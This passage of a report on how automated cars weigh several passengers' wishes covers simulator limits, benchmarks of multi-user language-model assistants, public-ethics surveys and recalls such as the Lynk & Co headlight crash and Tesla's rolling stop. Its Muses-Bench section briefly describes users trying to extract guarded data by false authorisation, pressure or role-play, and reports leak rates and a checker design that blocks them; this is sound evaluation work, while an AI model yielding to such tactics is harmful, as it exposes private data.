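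This is arithmetic, not a simulation, and averaging is only one way to combine passengers' preferences. The existing simulator could test the effect by putting Zoey in the same traffic alone, with Alice, and with five copies of Alice, and recording Zoey's sickness, the shortest time to collision and the number of overrides. If the time to collision fell as passengers were added, the extra passengers would be gaining speed by putting people in other cars at greater risk, even though the weight on crash risk had stayed at one half.

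### What a simulated road leaves out

Simulated cars usually have better information than real ones. The planner built by Mo and colleagues receives the exact position and speed of every vehicle around it, and predicts their movements with the same driver model that the simulator uses to move them. Its forecasts are therefore about as accurate as possible. A supervisor that predicts 1.5 seconds ahead would make more mistakes with real drivers, who text, hesitate and change their minds.

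The tests by Penlington and colleagues use recorded traffic, so the other vehicles repeat their original movements whatever the automated car does. If the car moves into a gap, the driver behind does not brake or close the gap. The lack of response can make a lane change look more dangerous than it is, or hide the fact that it works only because another driver has to slow down.

The passengers are even less realistic. Alice, Bob and Zoey have fixed tastes and perfectly measurable emotions. Karagulle's eight participants were real, but they judged drives on a screen, so they saw hard braking without feeling it. The cyclist in Suryana's study is a formula in which comfort falls when the car gets close or follows for too long, so the simulation can't reveal discomfort from anything the formula leaves out.

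Rare events are the hardest to cover. All the episodes that Mo and colleagues ran with their full method add up to about 58 hours of driving, and many of the evaluation episodes repeated the same traffic. A car that crashed once every 19 hours on average would have about a 5% chance of driving 58 hours without a crash. Fatal accidents are far rarer than that, even with human drivers. A simulator can run for millions of hours, but its results will be only as reliable as its model of the unusual things people do just before a crash.

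## Tests of language-model assistants that serve several users

The controllers in those simulations received each passenger's wishes as numbers. Real passengers express their wishes in speech, which some cars now interpret with a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026) describes the car industry's increasing use of assistants built on these models for navigation and for questions about the manual, such as how to install a child seat. The competition invited teams to build tools that find questions an assistant answers without a necessary safety warning.

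Some assistants also control features of the car, such as its temperature settings, windows and fog lights. When several people are on board, the assistant has to work out who is speaking and whose request to follow.

### One role for every speaker

Chat software mostly assumes a conversation between one person and one assistant. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) explains that standard chat formats put all human input into a single "user" role. If three passengers speak, the surrounding software has to combine their words into one block of text, perhaps with a name before each remark. The model receives these names as ordinary text, much as it would receive a passenger's claim to own the car.

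*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that training reinforces the problem. Models first learn to give one reply to one combined context. They then learn from human preferences, which this training typically reduces to a single score per reply. A single score can't show that one passenger would love a reply and another would hate it.

Tests for cars often also assume a single speaker. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), a project by BMW and the Korean university KAIST, scores Korean-language assistants on 13 measures, including politeness and whether the assistant asks a question when a request is unclear. Models did relatively badly at asking such questions, though the team thinks this is partly because the judgements are subjective. Each dialogue has only one speaker, so the test doesn't cover a request like "make it warmer for me" in a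 car with three people.

### Muses-Bench: obeying a ranking of users

Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench to test models that serve several users with different levels of authority. They released it in April 2026 and have since added newer models. Their formal objective combines a weighted sum with hard constraints:

maximise Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*), subject to *a* ∈ *F*.

Here *U*ᵢ(*a*) is how well action *a* serves user *i*, *w*ᵢ is that user's weight, and *F* is the set of actions that an explicit policy allows. Under the policy's precedence rule, the assistant may not satisfy one user's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with more authority. The policy also restricts who may see private information.

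Authority levels in the benchmark run from 1 to 10. The precedence rule prevents five junior engineers at level 2 from together outweighing a chief executive at level 9, as they would if the levels were the only weights.

This objective applies strict priority to people, and it does not protect anyone outside the conversation. In the cyclist example, if A has the most authority and asks for the close pass (R), R satisfies the precedence rule. A carmaker that used this objective would have to add a clearance limit to *F*.

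Muses-Bench has three kinds of task:

- **Following instructions.** Between 2 and 10 users make requests, some of which conflict. For example, a chief executive orders a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it. In one set of tasks the model lists the requests it accepts, and in another it carries them out.
- **Controlling access.** The model guards a resource such as a salary database and may share it only with listed users. Others try to get in by claiming authorisation, applying pressure or playing a role.
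- **Scheduling a meeting.** The model has to find a time that suits every required participant. In half the cases, some people reveal their constraints only when asked.

The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the 26 models.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised users | Scheduling meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
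| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

Of the 26 models, GLM-5.3 has the highest average, at 90.5, and Llama 3 8B has the lowest, at 41.8. Newer versions are not always better at choosing requests. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5 on this, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1, GPT-5.4 scored 74.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.9. GPT-5.2 accepted only about 46% of the requests it should have. A carmaker that updates the model behind its assistant would therefore need to repeat its tests.

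The score for choosing requests also suits an office better than a car. It is twice the number of correctly accepted requests, divided by the number accepted plus the number that the model should have accepted. Suppose a model should accept four requests. It scores 6/7, or 0.86, if it wrongly refuses one of them, and 8/9, or 0.89, if it accepts all four and a fifth that it should have refused. In a car, wrongly refusing to change the music would therefore lower the score more than wrongly agreeing to open a door into traffic.

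### How much conflict matters

Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3, from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 86% to 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The tasks with conflicts also contain different instructions, so disagreement isn't the only possible cause. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues removed the other users' requests and gave four models requests from single users. For the conflict tasks, they kept only the requests of the users with the most authority.

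| Model | Conflict tasks, all users | Conflict tasks, one user at a time | No-conflict tasks, one user at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.6% | 66.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3% | 77.7% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.7% | 55.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.2% | 71.2% | 66.9% |

GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-30B did better when the other users were removed, so competing requests probably lowered their performance. GPT-5.2 hardly changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse. These two models still did much better on the no-conflict tasks, which suggests that the conflict tasks contain harder instructions. Their drop on the conflict tasks is therefore weak evidence that disagreement between users lowers their performance.

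Other control experiments give clearer evidence that the mix of users affects accuracy. In one, Yang and colleagues gave the most authority to the person with the most junior job title and told the models to ignore titles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, while that of the other three models barely changed. A car assistant with a similar bias could obey a parent over the teenager who booked the ride, regardless of the carmaker's policy.

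In the meeting task, letting one organiser speak for everyone raised the success rate of all four models by 15 to 32 points, although the participants' calendars stayed the same. Keeping track of separate people therefore seems to be difficult in itself. In one transcript, Llama 3 70B wrote that everyone had agreed on Wednesday at 10:30, after a required participant had said he couldn't come then.

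Models can also follow a rule less reliably as a conversation gets longer. Claude Sonnet 5's score for keeping secrets fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. The effect of having other users present varied by model. GPT-5.2 leaked secrets in 32% of conversations when the attacker was alone, but in none when authorised users were also present. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept secrets better when the attacker was alone. A test with one passenger may therefore not predict how an assistant behaves with several, or the reverse.

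### VehicleMemBench: three people who share a car

*VehicleMemBench* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) tests assistants in a simulated car. It has 50 groups of three people who share a vehicle. Each group has a history of about 80 events, told in dialogues that average 93,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In these dialogues, people state preferences, change their minds and correct mistakes amid much unrelated talk. The assistant then gets ten requests per group, or 500 in all, and can use 111 functions in 23 device modules, such as seats, lights, windows and navigation.

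The software scores a request by running the correct commands from the same starting state and comparing the final settings with those the assistant produced. The main score counts a request as correct only if the settings match, with some leeway for a few text entries. No person or other model has to judge the result.

In 149 of the requests, people want different settings for the same device, and the assistant has to work out whose preference applies on the current trip. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 92.62% of these right when it received the relevant memory, 67.79% when it relied on a summary it had written and updated daily, and 22.60% with no memory.

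Most memory methods had more trouble with preferences that depend on a condition, such as driving at night or having a child on board, than with conflicts between people. Using its own summaries, another model, Qwen3-Max, got 67.79% of the conflicts right but only 51.96% of the conditional requests. This matters for safety because a preference that is fine in one situation, such as having all the lights off when the car is parked, can be dangerous in another.

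The benchmark gives an assistant full marks for matching the expected settings and does not separately check whether those settings are safe. If a user's remembered preference were unsafe on a particular road, an assistant that refused to apply it would lose the point.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview also wrote the event histories and the reference answers, which may have helped it come first. People checked this material and corrected 62 of the 500 answers. The leading models have since been superseded, and the Muses-Bench results include successors to GPT-5 and GLM-5, for example. Newer models may remember more, but the test gives little reason to assume so, since GLM-5 and the older GLM-4.7 both scored exactly 55% with their own summaries.

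### Moving the rules out of the model

Yang and colleagues tried to improve performance by stating the policy more clearly in the assistants' instructions, with a verified list of users and a step-by-step procedure for settling conflicts. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B and fell by 5.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, instead put the policy into code around the model. They argue that who has permission, what is restricted and whose instructions come first are settled facts, which a model has no need to work out from a conversation. Their system, from June 2026, has four parts:

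1. A gatekeeper, written in ordinary code, records each user's permissions before any model runs.
2. A mediator uses a model to plan how to treat each user, within an order of authority that it can't change.
3. A separate copy of the model answers each user and sees only that user's conversation, so one user can't slip instructions into another's.
4. A checker, also ordinary code, inspects every reply. It replaces any reply that would leak a secret with a refusal and sends back replies that break a formatting instruction.

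The system was tested on two of the three Muses-Bench tasks. All four models kept every secret when using it, compared with 92.6% to 100% of secrets without it. The table shows the other main gains.

| Model | Authorised requests served | Accuracy when users conflict |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.7% → 98.9% | 87.0% → 97.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 71.5% → 99.2% | 85.1% → 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.7% → 99.1% | 58.1% → 92.3% |
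| GPT-4.1 nano | 25.7% → 58.9% | 30.9% → 78.1% |

The perfect score for secrets is less impressive than it looks because the checker and the benchmark both search replies for the same listed pieces of secret text. The checker therefore stops every leak that the benchmark would count. Both could miss a hint or paraphrase that isn't on the list.

The checker also applies the benchmark's own formatting tests before the final answer, but this explains only part of the gain in accuracy. GPT-4.1 nano had already reached 71.6% on the conflict tasks before any corrections, so most of its improvement came from planning and from answering users separately. The system uses many more model calls and tokens, but in a test with DeepSeek it finished 11% sooner because it answers users in parallel.

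Like a vehicle's safety supervisor, the checker can override a model without relying on the model's judgement. Some cabin rules would be easy to write as code, such as one against switching off the headlights while the car is moving in the dark. A rule about how much room to leave a cyclist would be harder, because the code would need to predict where the car and the cyclist will be.

Fan and colleagues make the core goals of the highest-ranked users a hard constraint, so the clearance rule would also have to rank above the users. Otherwise, a passenger with the highest rank could insist on the close pass.

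### Inferring what a passenger wants

*Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?*, from July 2026, trains a model to infer what passengers want when they don't say it, and to choose an aggressive, standard or conservative driving style. For the training data, 226 adults described trips in questionnaires and interviews, which yielded 1,120 records. GPT-4o then wrote a variant of each record with small changes that called for a different style.

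The model infers the passenger's goal, urgency, condition, preference and tolerance for risk, then picks a destination and a driving style. On 240 real records it had not seen, it chose the right style 85.42% of the time, compared with 60.83% before training. The score treats all errors alike, so choosing an aggressive style for a passenger who needs a gentle ride counts the same as choosing the standard style for that passenger.

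The model averaged 51.25% across destination and style when given only the passengers' words, and 83.34% when also given all the other inputs, including a description of the situation.

In one record, a mother is rushing to hospital with a one-month-old baby in her arms and asks for a very smooth ride. The model rated her urgency as high but chose the conservative style. Her husband is with her, but the record lists him only as "social context", with no wishes of his own. The dataset therefore has only one user per ride, the same limitation as the chat format.

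The researchers warn that misreading a passenger could lead the car to drive inappropriately when safety is at stake. They add that deploying such a system too early could disproportionately affect vulnerable passengers. All the participants were adults, so the data include no child's own account of a ride. The researchers also note that two people who both like an "aggressive" style may disagree about following distance or overtaking. They tested the system only on written records and in simulation, and regard it as a research prototype that needs fail-safe constraints and human oversight. In their design, the planner's existing safety constraints still apply whatever style the model picks.

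### From cabin requests to steering and braking

*From Intent to Action* (September 2026) is the benchmark closest to vehicle safety. Each scenario combines a spoken command with the speaker's role, their authorisation, the state of the vehicle and the functions available. The model has to choose one of seven decisions before the car acts. Treating authorisation and vehicle state as separate inputs makes sense, because an owner who is authorised to open the boot could ask to do so at motorway speed, when it would be unsafe. The benchmark tests the decision to allow a command but not any manoeuvre that might follow.

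The office tests are further removed from driving. Muses-Bench checks things like word counts, and its labels correctly identify who wrote each message, whereas an assistant in a car would have to tell voices apart over road noise. Failure rates on Muses-Bench are therefore poor estimates of how often a car would obey the wrong passenger, and they do not measure how often it would hit someone.

The tests are still relevant to driving because an assistant can set the planner's goals. Suppose it mistakes A's request to hurry for a request from C, who is ill and has priority. If the planner has a fixed clearance limit, the car passes later (Q) instead of waiting (P), and C feels sick. If the limit is only a weight that the assistant can adjust, the same mistake can produce the close pass. Even the best models sometimes failed to follow a stated rule, which is enough evidence to reject a design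 in which only the model's judgement protects the cyclist. The tests can't show whether a well-built planner would limit the effects of such mistakes.

A more direct test would connect an assistant to a planner and extend the earlier idea of having passengers swap roles. In the same cyclist scene, passengers could also imitate each other's voices, falsely claim to own the car, or repeat a refused request ten times. The car should still keep its minimum clearance from the cyclist.

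## What studies of passengers and the public show

Someone has to choose a planner's weights, priorities and limits, however well it applies them. To guide these choices, researchers have asked people to rate rides, choose between hypothetical crashes and debate what a car should do. A designer who treats the answers as a measure of acceptable risk could build a car that passengers like but that is dangerous to cyclists.

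### Rating a ride

In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) tested the common assumption that people want an automated car to drive the way they do. Sitting in a car cabin on a moving platform, 42 participants first steered along a simulated German country road with more than 30 bends while software controlled the speed. The researchers secretly recorded the steering and later played it back as one of four automated driving styles, in dry weather and in rain.

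The passive style took bends gently and moved about 22 centimetres away from oncoming lorries. The centred style aimed for the middle of the lane, and the sporty style cut corners and took them faster. The table gives average ratings out of 10.

| Driving style | Comfort | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.40 | 8.34 |
| Centred | 7.92 | 7.94 |
| Replay of the participant's own steering | 7.06 | 6.96 |
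| Sporty | 5.80 | 5.73 |

Only 18% of participants clearly recognised their own steering. Half had never used a driving simulator, so some may have been objecting more to their clumsy steering in an unfamiliar machine than to their usual style. Earlier findings conflict on whether people prefer to be driven the way they drive. Still, the result is a reason to ask how a driver likes to be driven before copying that person's habits into a planner.

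Ten of the 42 participants left early with motion sickness, so the ratings come from the other 32. The ratings therefore leave out the people most like C, the carsick passenger in the cyclist example.

The study supports designers starting with weights that produce a gentle driving style and adjusting them to conditions. Rain lowered the sporty style's comfort rating from 6.25 to 5.34, so weights learned on dry roads may not suit wet ones. Self-described angry drivers gave lower comfort ratings, but the correlation was only −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation, so personality was a poor guide to comfort. The study also can't show how many minutes of delay passengers would accept for a gentler ride, because nobody in the simulator needed to arrive anywhere on time.

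In *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2023) questioned 161 people before and after they rode an automated shuttle in Dunedin, Florida, in 2022. The shuttle's top speed was 20 kilometres per hour, and a research assistant on board counted the abrupt stops. Participants said how comfortable they felt as riders, then how they would feel as pedestrians near the shuttle and as drivers sharing the road with it.

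Participants' attitudes worsened more when they answered as pedestrians or drivers than when they answered as riders. They were most concerned about abrupt stops when answering as drivers, perhaps because a driver behind the shuttle would have to stop too. But everyone answered after sitting inside the shuttle, so the study did not measure how people on the street reacted to it.

In both studies, people rated the ride from their own point of view. The shuttle can carry ten passengers, but the study's questionnaire had no question about whether people riding together wanted different things. The ratings can help set one person's comfort weights, but they don't show how to combine several people's weights or whose wishes should come first.

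### The gap between feeling safe and being safe

Long and colleagues describe their questions before the ride as about safety and those after it as about comfort, but the answers to both ranged from "very uncomfortable" to "very comfortable". Comfort and safety are easy to confuse, since people who feel uneasy in a car often say that it feels unsafe. However, a passenger can observe very little of what determines the risk of injury.

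Suppose an automated car brakes unnecessarily once every 100 rides and crashes once every million. Someone who takes 500 rides a year would experience, on average, five of these false alarms a year and one crash every 2,000 years. If an engineer made the brakes less sensitive, halving the false alarms but tripling the crashes, passengers would probably rate the car higher. Even at the higher crash rate, a survey of 10,000 rides would include only 0.03 crashes on average, so it would almost certainly not detect the increase.

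The simulator study shows that driving style can affect how reliable people think an automated vehicle is. On a five-point scale, participants rated a system failure as more likely with the sporty style (2.60) than with the passive one (2.15), although both styles came from the same control software with different settings. Their unease had some basis, because fast cornering leaves less grip in reserve, but the ratings don't measure how much more dangerous the sporty style would be on a real road.

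People can also respond to things they barely notice. Only 15% of participants saw clear differences in how the driving styles reacted to oncoming traffic. Yet participants' relaxation scores fell when a lorry approached under every style except the passive one, which moved over the most. Moving over may well be safer too, but if there is a cyclist at the edge of the road, it could reassure the passenger while leaving the cyclist less room.

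Passengers' sense of safety affects actual safety when it changes what they do. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts, one of whom warned that passengers who feel unsafe may intervene and create a dangerous situation. A designer can account for this by estimating how often passengers would take over and how many crashes would result. If the designer instead added passengers' comfort ratings to the safety score, a smooth ride could offset passing too close to another road user.

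### Choosing who dies on a screen

Surveys about crashes usually ask people to choose who dies. The best known is the Moral Machine, an online experiment whose results appeared in 2018. In its scenarios, as *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* describes them, an automated car's brakes fail and the car must kill one of two groups, such as its passengers or the pedestrians ahead. The experiment varied factors such as the people's age, gender and social status, and whether they were obeying the law.

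Published counts of Moral Machine participants differ. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* gives 1.3 million respondents from 233 countries and territories, while *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* gives more than three million people and 30 million responses by October 2017. Many visitors didn't finish, and the first paper used only the 51,122 people, about 4% of its total, who had answered all 13 dilemmas once.

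The Moral Machine found large differences between cultures, and its participants tended to favour younger people over older ones. Its large sample can detect small differences between participants, but sample size doesn't correct for self-selection, and people who chose to visit a viral website may differ from the general public.

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2016) reports six studies run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks. Participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of people, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred for themselves cars that would always protect their passengers. They also opposed laws requiring the sacrifice and said such laws would make them less willing to buy an automated car.

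The preprint, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), reports a study of 376 participants in which the median rating for the morality of the sacrifice was 70, about the same whether a human or an algorithm made the choice. When people imagined a family member in the car with them, their average rating fell but stayed above the midpoint of the scale (95% confidence interval 54 to 66).

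Imagining a companion in the car made a bigger difference to which car people would buy. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), which reviews these studies, reports that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimises deaths, while those who imagined riding with a co-worker or family member preferred the one that protects its passengers. The review adds that a car that minimises deaths would sacrifice four passengers only if at least four pedestrians were at risk, so additional passengers make even this car more protective of its occupants. These passengers' lives are at stake, whereas the hurried passengers in the cyclist example would lose only a few minutes.

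### Approving of one car and buying another

People can approve of a rule for everyone and still want an exception for themselves. If every car minimises deaths, each person is safer on average, because they are more likely to be in the larger group. But each person would be safer still in a car that prioritises its own passengers. Gogoll and Müller describe this as a prisoner's dilemma.

The two answers may be consistent. People can think an act is moral without wanting to buy a product that does it, just as many think they should give more to charity than they do. Someone might also accept a rule that binds everybody but refuse to be the only one who follows it. This second explanation fits the opposition to legal enforcement less well, since a law would bind everybody.

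Bonnefon and colleagues warn that requiring cars to minimise deaths could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. In an invented example, a country has 1,000 road deaths a year without automated cars, 200 if everyone uses automated cars that protect their passengers, and 190 if everyone uses ones that minimise total deaths. If a law requires cars that minimise deaths and 10% of people refuse to switch, there would be about 271 deaths, assuming deaths fall in proportion to the number of people who switch. The law saves lives only if fewer than about 1.2% refuse.

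The warning depends on people doing what they said they would do in a survey from 2015, when hardly any of them could have ridden in a driverless car. It also matters less for robotaxis, whose passengers don't buy the vehicle or choose its crash settings. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions against drawing early conclusions from such surveys because they may not reflect the real situation.

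### Replications and objections

Later experiments support the finding that people's answers depend on whom they imagine being. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, people who took the passenger's perspective were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who took the pedestrian's perspective were the most willing. All groups became more willing as the number of pedestrians rose. With five or more pedestrians, people answering as pedestrians and as neutral observers agreed, but those answering as passengers were still less willing. A survey of only car buyers will therefore show more support for protecting passengers than a survey of people on foot.

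The preference for saving more lives also appears when people have to act. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), participants drove a virtual car towards groups of virtual people and mostly spared the larger group. One condition involved sacrificing themselves, but they faced no real danger, so this is weak evidence about what people would accept from a car they ride in.

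Other evidence conflicts on whether people judge automated cars more harshly than human drivers. In *Humans, machines, and double standards*, participants judged a human driver's actions as more justified than the same actions by an automated car, whereas Bonnefon and colleagues found little difference. In both cases, participants thought well of actions that saved the most lives. If the double standard is real, a car that copies a careful human driver exactly may still get more blame than the driver would after a crash.

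The strongest criticisms concern the dilemmas themselves. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* points out that the Moral Machine assumed the car could identify everyone with certainty and predict exactly who would die. A real planner has only estimates, for example that an object is probably a cyclist and that a collision carries a small chance of several different injuries. Critics cited in *Machine Ethics* add that engineers should work out how to avoid killing anyone rather than whom to kill.

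Defenders of the dilemmas reply that small choices add up. A car that always leaves slightly more room on one side shifts a little risk each time, and over millions of trips such design choices produce a ratio of passenger deaths to pedestrian deaths, even if no car ever faces a choice between two groups. This is a good reason to ask the public how risk should be distributed. But it would make more sense to ask about the ratio directly, with realistic probabilities, than to infer people's preferences from their answers to a story about failed brakes.

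Studies that force people to choose between deaths can show whether people think numbers, roles or lawbreaking should matter in a crash. They can't be used to set a weight for comfort or a minimum clearance, because neither is among the options. The pilot study by Karagulle and colleagues, in which people chose between ordinary simulated drives, is a better source for comfort weights, though it was much smaller.

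### Experts on an ordinary overtaking decision

The 18 experts, 12 academics and six people working in industry, considered a situation much closer to everyday driving. A passenger has an important meeting, and the car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The other lane is empty, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and through referrals.

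Only one expert, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, explicitly said that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several thought it should overtake despite the lines. They argued that waiting would hold up traffic and frustrate the passenger, and that a car close behind may stress the cyclist. Five predicted that a human would take control and overtake anyway, so if the car strictly follows the rule, an impatient driver may just make the decision instead.

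Suryana and colleagues conclude that the experts put safety ahead of efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. Traffic law mattered as long as it didn't conflict with more important goals. A planner couldn't choose a manoeuvre from this ranking alone, because the experts meant different things by safety and didn't agree on how to measure a violation of it. One thought safety required the car to stay behind the cyclist and avoid a risky manoeuvre. Another thought it required overtaking, because a slow car disrupts traffic.

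The ranking is also partly the researchers' interpretation. Their questions about the cyclist were mainly about what would happen next and why, and some experts gave several reasons without ranking them. One said that the car should keep an adequate distance from the cyclist, but a planner needs a specific distance. Interviews like these are useful for finding considerations that designers have overlooked, such as the stress of being followed. They can suggest an order of priority but can't set a numerical limit, and the views of 18 experts can't be taken to represent those of the cyclists it would affect.

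### A group that changed its mind

Most surveys don't require people to defend their answers. For *Ethical autonomous vehicles*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku in Finland, Saarinen (2024) interviewed five people about crash dilemmas, then had them discuss the same dilemmas together online for about 70 minutes. He asked them to give reasons and consider each other's arguments, and recorded how their answers changed.

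In one scenario, the car must sacrifice its three passengers or hit one innocent pedestrian. Three of the five participants first chose to hit the pedestrian, because that meant fewer deaths. After the discussion, all five chose to sacrifice the passengers, reasoning that passengers choose to use the car and benefit from it, while the pedestrian does neither. Saarinen calls this confining harm rather than minimising it.

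The group made an exception for people who break the law. The participants agreed that if three pedestrians cross illegally, the car should hit them and spare its single passenger. They thought people would otherwise have less reason to follow traffic rules. This is a harsh penalty for jaywalking, and it would be hard to defend if the pedestrians were children who didn't understand the danger.

Discussion also reduced support for using age. Three participants initially wanted the car to spare a child and hit an older person, but only one still did afterwards. The other two became convinced that a car able to rank people could discriminate in other ways and would need intrusive personal data.

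The argument for confining harm to passengers is strongest when the passenger is an adult who knows how the car behaves and chooses to ride in it. It is weaker for a sleeping child, who did not choose to ride. Someone who books the ride but isn't in the car makes a choice without facing any of the danger. A rule based on choice would have to distinguish between occupants of the same car, and the participants' simple rule does not.

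Five people are too few to represent the public. Saarinen picked them partly for their ability to argue, which mostly meant they had a degree, and he acknowledges that they came from similar backgrounds. All five took part in the same discussion, so they amount to one group, and a persuasive member could have led it to a different conclusion. Agreement after a discussion can come from better reasons or from a wish to get along. The thesis still shows that people's first answers can be unstable, which is a problem for designers who want to turn survey results directly into weights.

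### Majorities and the people at risk

Suppose a town has 950 people who travel only by car and 50 who cycle. A new setting saves each car passenger a few seconds per trip by letting cars pass cyclists more closely. If everyone votes for what suits them, the setting wins with 95% of the vote. The vote shows how many people gain and how many lose, but not that the passengers gain a few seconds while the cyclists risk serious injury.

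A larger survey would only measure the 95% more precisely. The result would mean more if everybody in the town cycled as often as they went by car, because each voter would then weigh the seconds saved against their own risk. As with the argument over small benefits, a majority's approval counts for less when other people bear the risk.

*Machine Ethics* objects more generally that ethics does not consist in copying what most people do. German law already applies this idea to one of the Moral Machine's findings. It bans weighing lives by personal characteristics, including age, even though participants in the online study tended to spare the younger person.

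On the other hand, somebody has to set the limits, and engineers have no better claim to do so than voters. Saarinen defends majority decisions as provisional, to be given up when someone finds a better solution. Democracies also set speed limits near schools by majority, but they usually hear from those affected first and pass laws that people can challenge in court. A manufacturer that uses a customer survey to decide how much room its cars leave cyclists gives those cyclists neither protection.

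## Records from vehicles on the road

On the night of 25 February 2026, the driver of a Lynk & Co Z20, a Chinese electric SUV, asked its voice assistant to turn off the reading lights. According to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*, the system apparently took this as a request to turn off every light on the car, and the headlights went out. Internet Info Agency's *Lynk & Co Z20 Headlight Glitch Causes Crash; Emergency OTA Fix Deployed* (2026) reported that the car was travelling fast on an unlit road. The driver asked the assistant to turn the headlights back on, but it replied that it could not complete the operation, and the car hit a guardrail.

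The driver blames the darkness for the crash, which is plausible. In Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving*, Mu Jun, a sales executive at Lynk & Co, acknowledged that a voice command had switched off the headlights of the moving Z20. The company had a software update ready by the next day. Drivers can now turn the headlights off only by hand while the car is moving, according to Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026).

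An assistant that handles ordinary speech will sometimes misread a request. This misreading became dangerous because the system didn't check what the command would do, so the assistant could switch off the headlights while the car was being driven on a dark road. Lynk & Co's update adds a hard constraint on voice commands, which holds however badly the assistant misunderstands. The announced rule covers only switching the headlights off. It doesn't address the assistant's failure to switch them back on, although turning headlights on is almost always safe.

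Only one person was giving instructions, so the crash came from a misread request rather than a conflict among occupants. It is therefore not evidence about whose wishes a car should put first. The new constraint would still be useful in a shared car because it applies equally to the owner and a child in the back seat.

Owners of other Chinese electric cars then tried similar commands. In *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, Ismail (2026) reports that the cars mostly blocked direct requests to turn off the headlights, but a vague request about "all lights" worked on some models. A constraint on the resulting state would block both kinds of request by rejecting any voice command that would leave a moving car without headlights in the dark. The tests were informal, so they don't show what share of cars has the fault.

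Zhang Xiang, of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association, told Global Times that voice recognition may need five to ten years or longer to mature. He saw the incident more as a stage in the technology's development than as a failure of quality. Some owners said such a basic safety flaw should never have occurred. The owners have the better argument, because a carmaker can block a dangerous command without waiting for voice recognition to improve.

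### Settings that relaxed a traffic rule

The Z20 did something its driver had not asked for, but a car with a driving-style setting can break the law while doing exactly what its user asked.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but in privately owned cars a driver has to supervise it. In October 2020, Tesla gave a limited group of users a function called "rolling stop", which let the car pass through a junction with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 kilometres per hour) without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions for using it. The function had to be enabled in the user's profile settings, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. The car also had to be travelling below 5.6 miles per hour already, with good visibility and no relevant moving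 cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby.

This design let a user's preference switch off one traffic rule and relied on other conditions to keep the junction safe. Many human drivers do much the same, and Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries. The weakness is that those conditions depend on what the software detects. If it fails to recognise a cyclist, it treats the cyclist as absent, and a full stop gives the car more time to detect them.

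After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the function with a software update. It could have tightened the conditions, but it removed the option for everyone. The preference-learning method that Karagulle and colleagues tested has the same effect.

A second recall, in February 2023, covered 362,758 vehicles. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) describes four situations in which FSD might break traffic laws or customs before some drivers stepped in. Three involved yellow lights, stop signs and turn-only lanes. The fourth involved changes in speed limit, where the car set its speed from the signs it detected, a "speed offset" the driver could adjust, or both. NHTSA warned more directly, in a summary quoted in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, that the system might not adequately account for drivers' adjustments "to exceed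 posted speed limits".

An offset raises the speed limit the planner uses, so it adds to any mistake in reading signs. Suppose a driver sets a 10% offset, and the car misses a sign that lowers the limit from 80 to 50 kilometres per hour. The car then travels at 88 kilometres per hour where the limit is 50.

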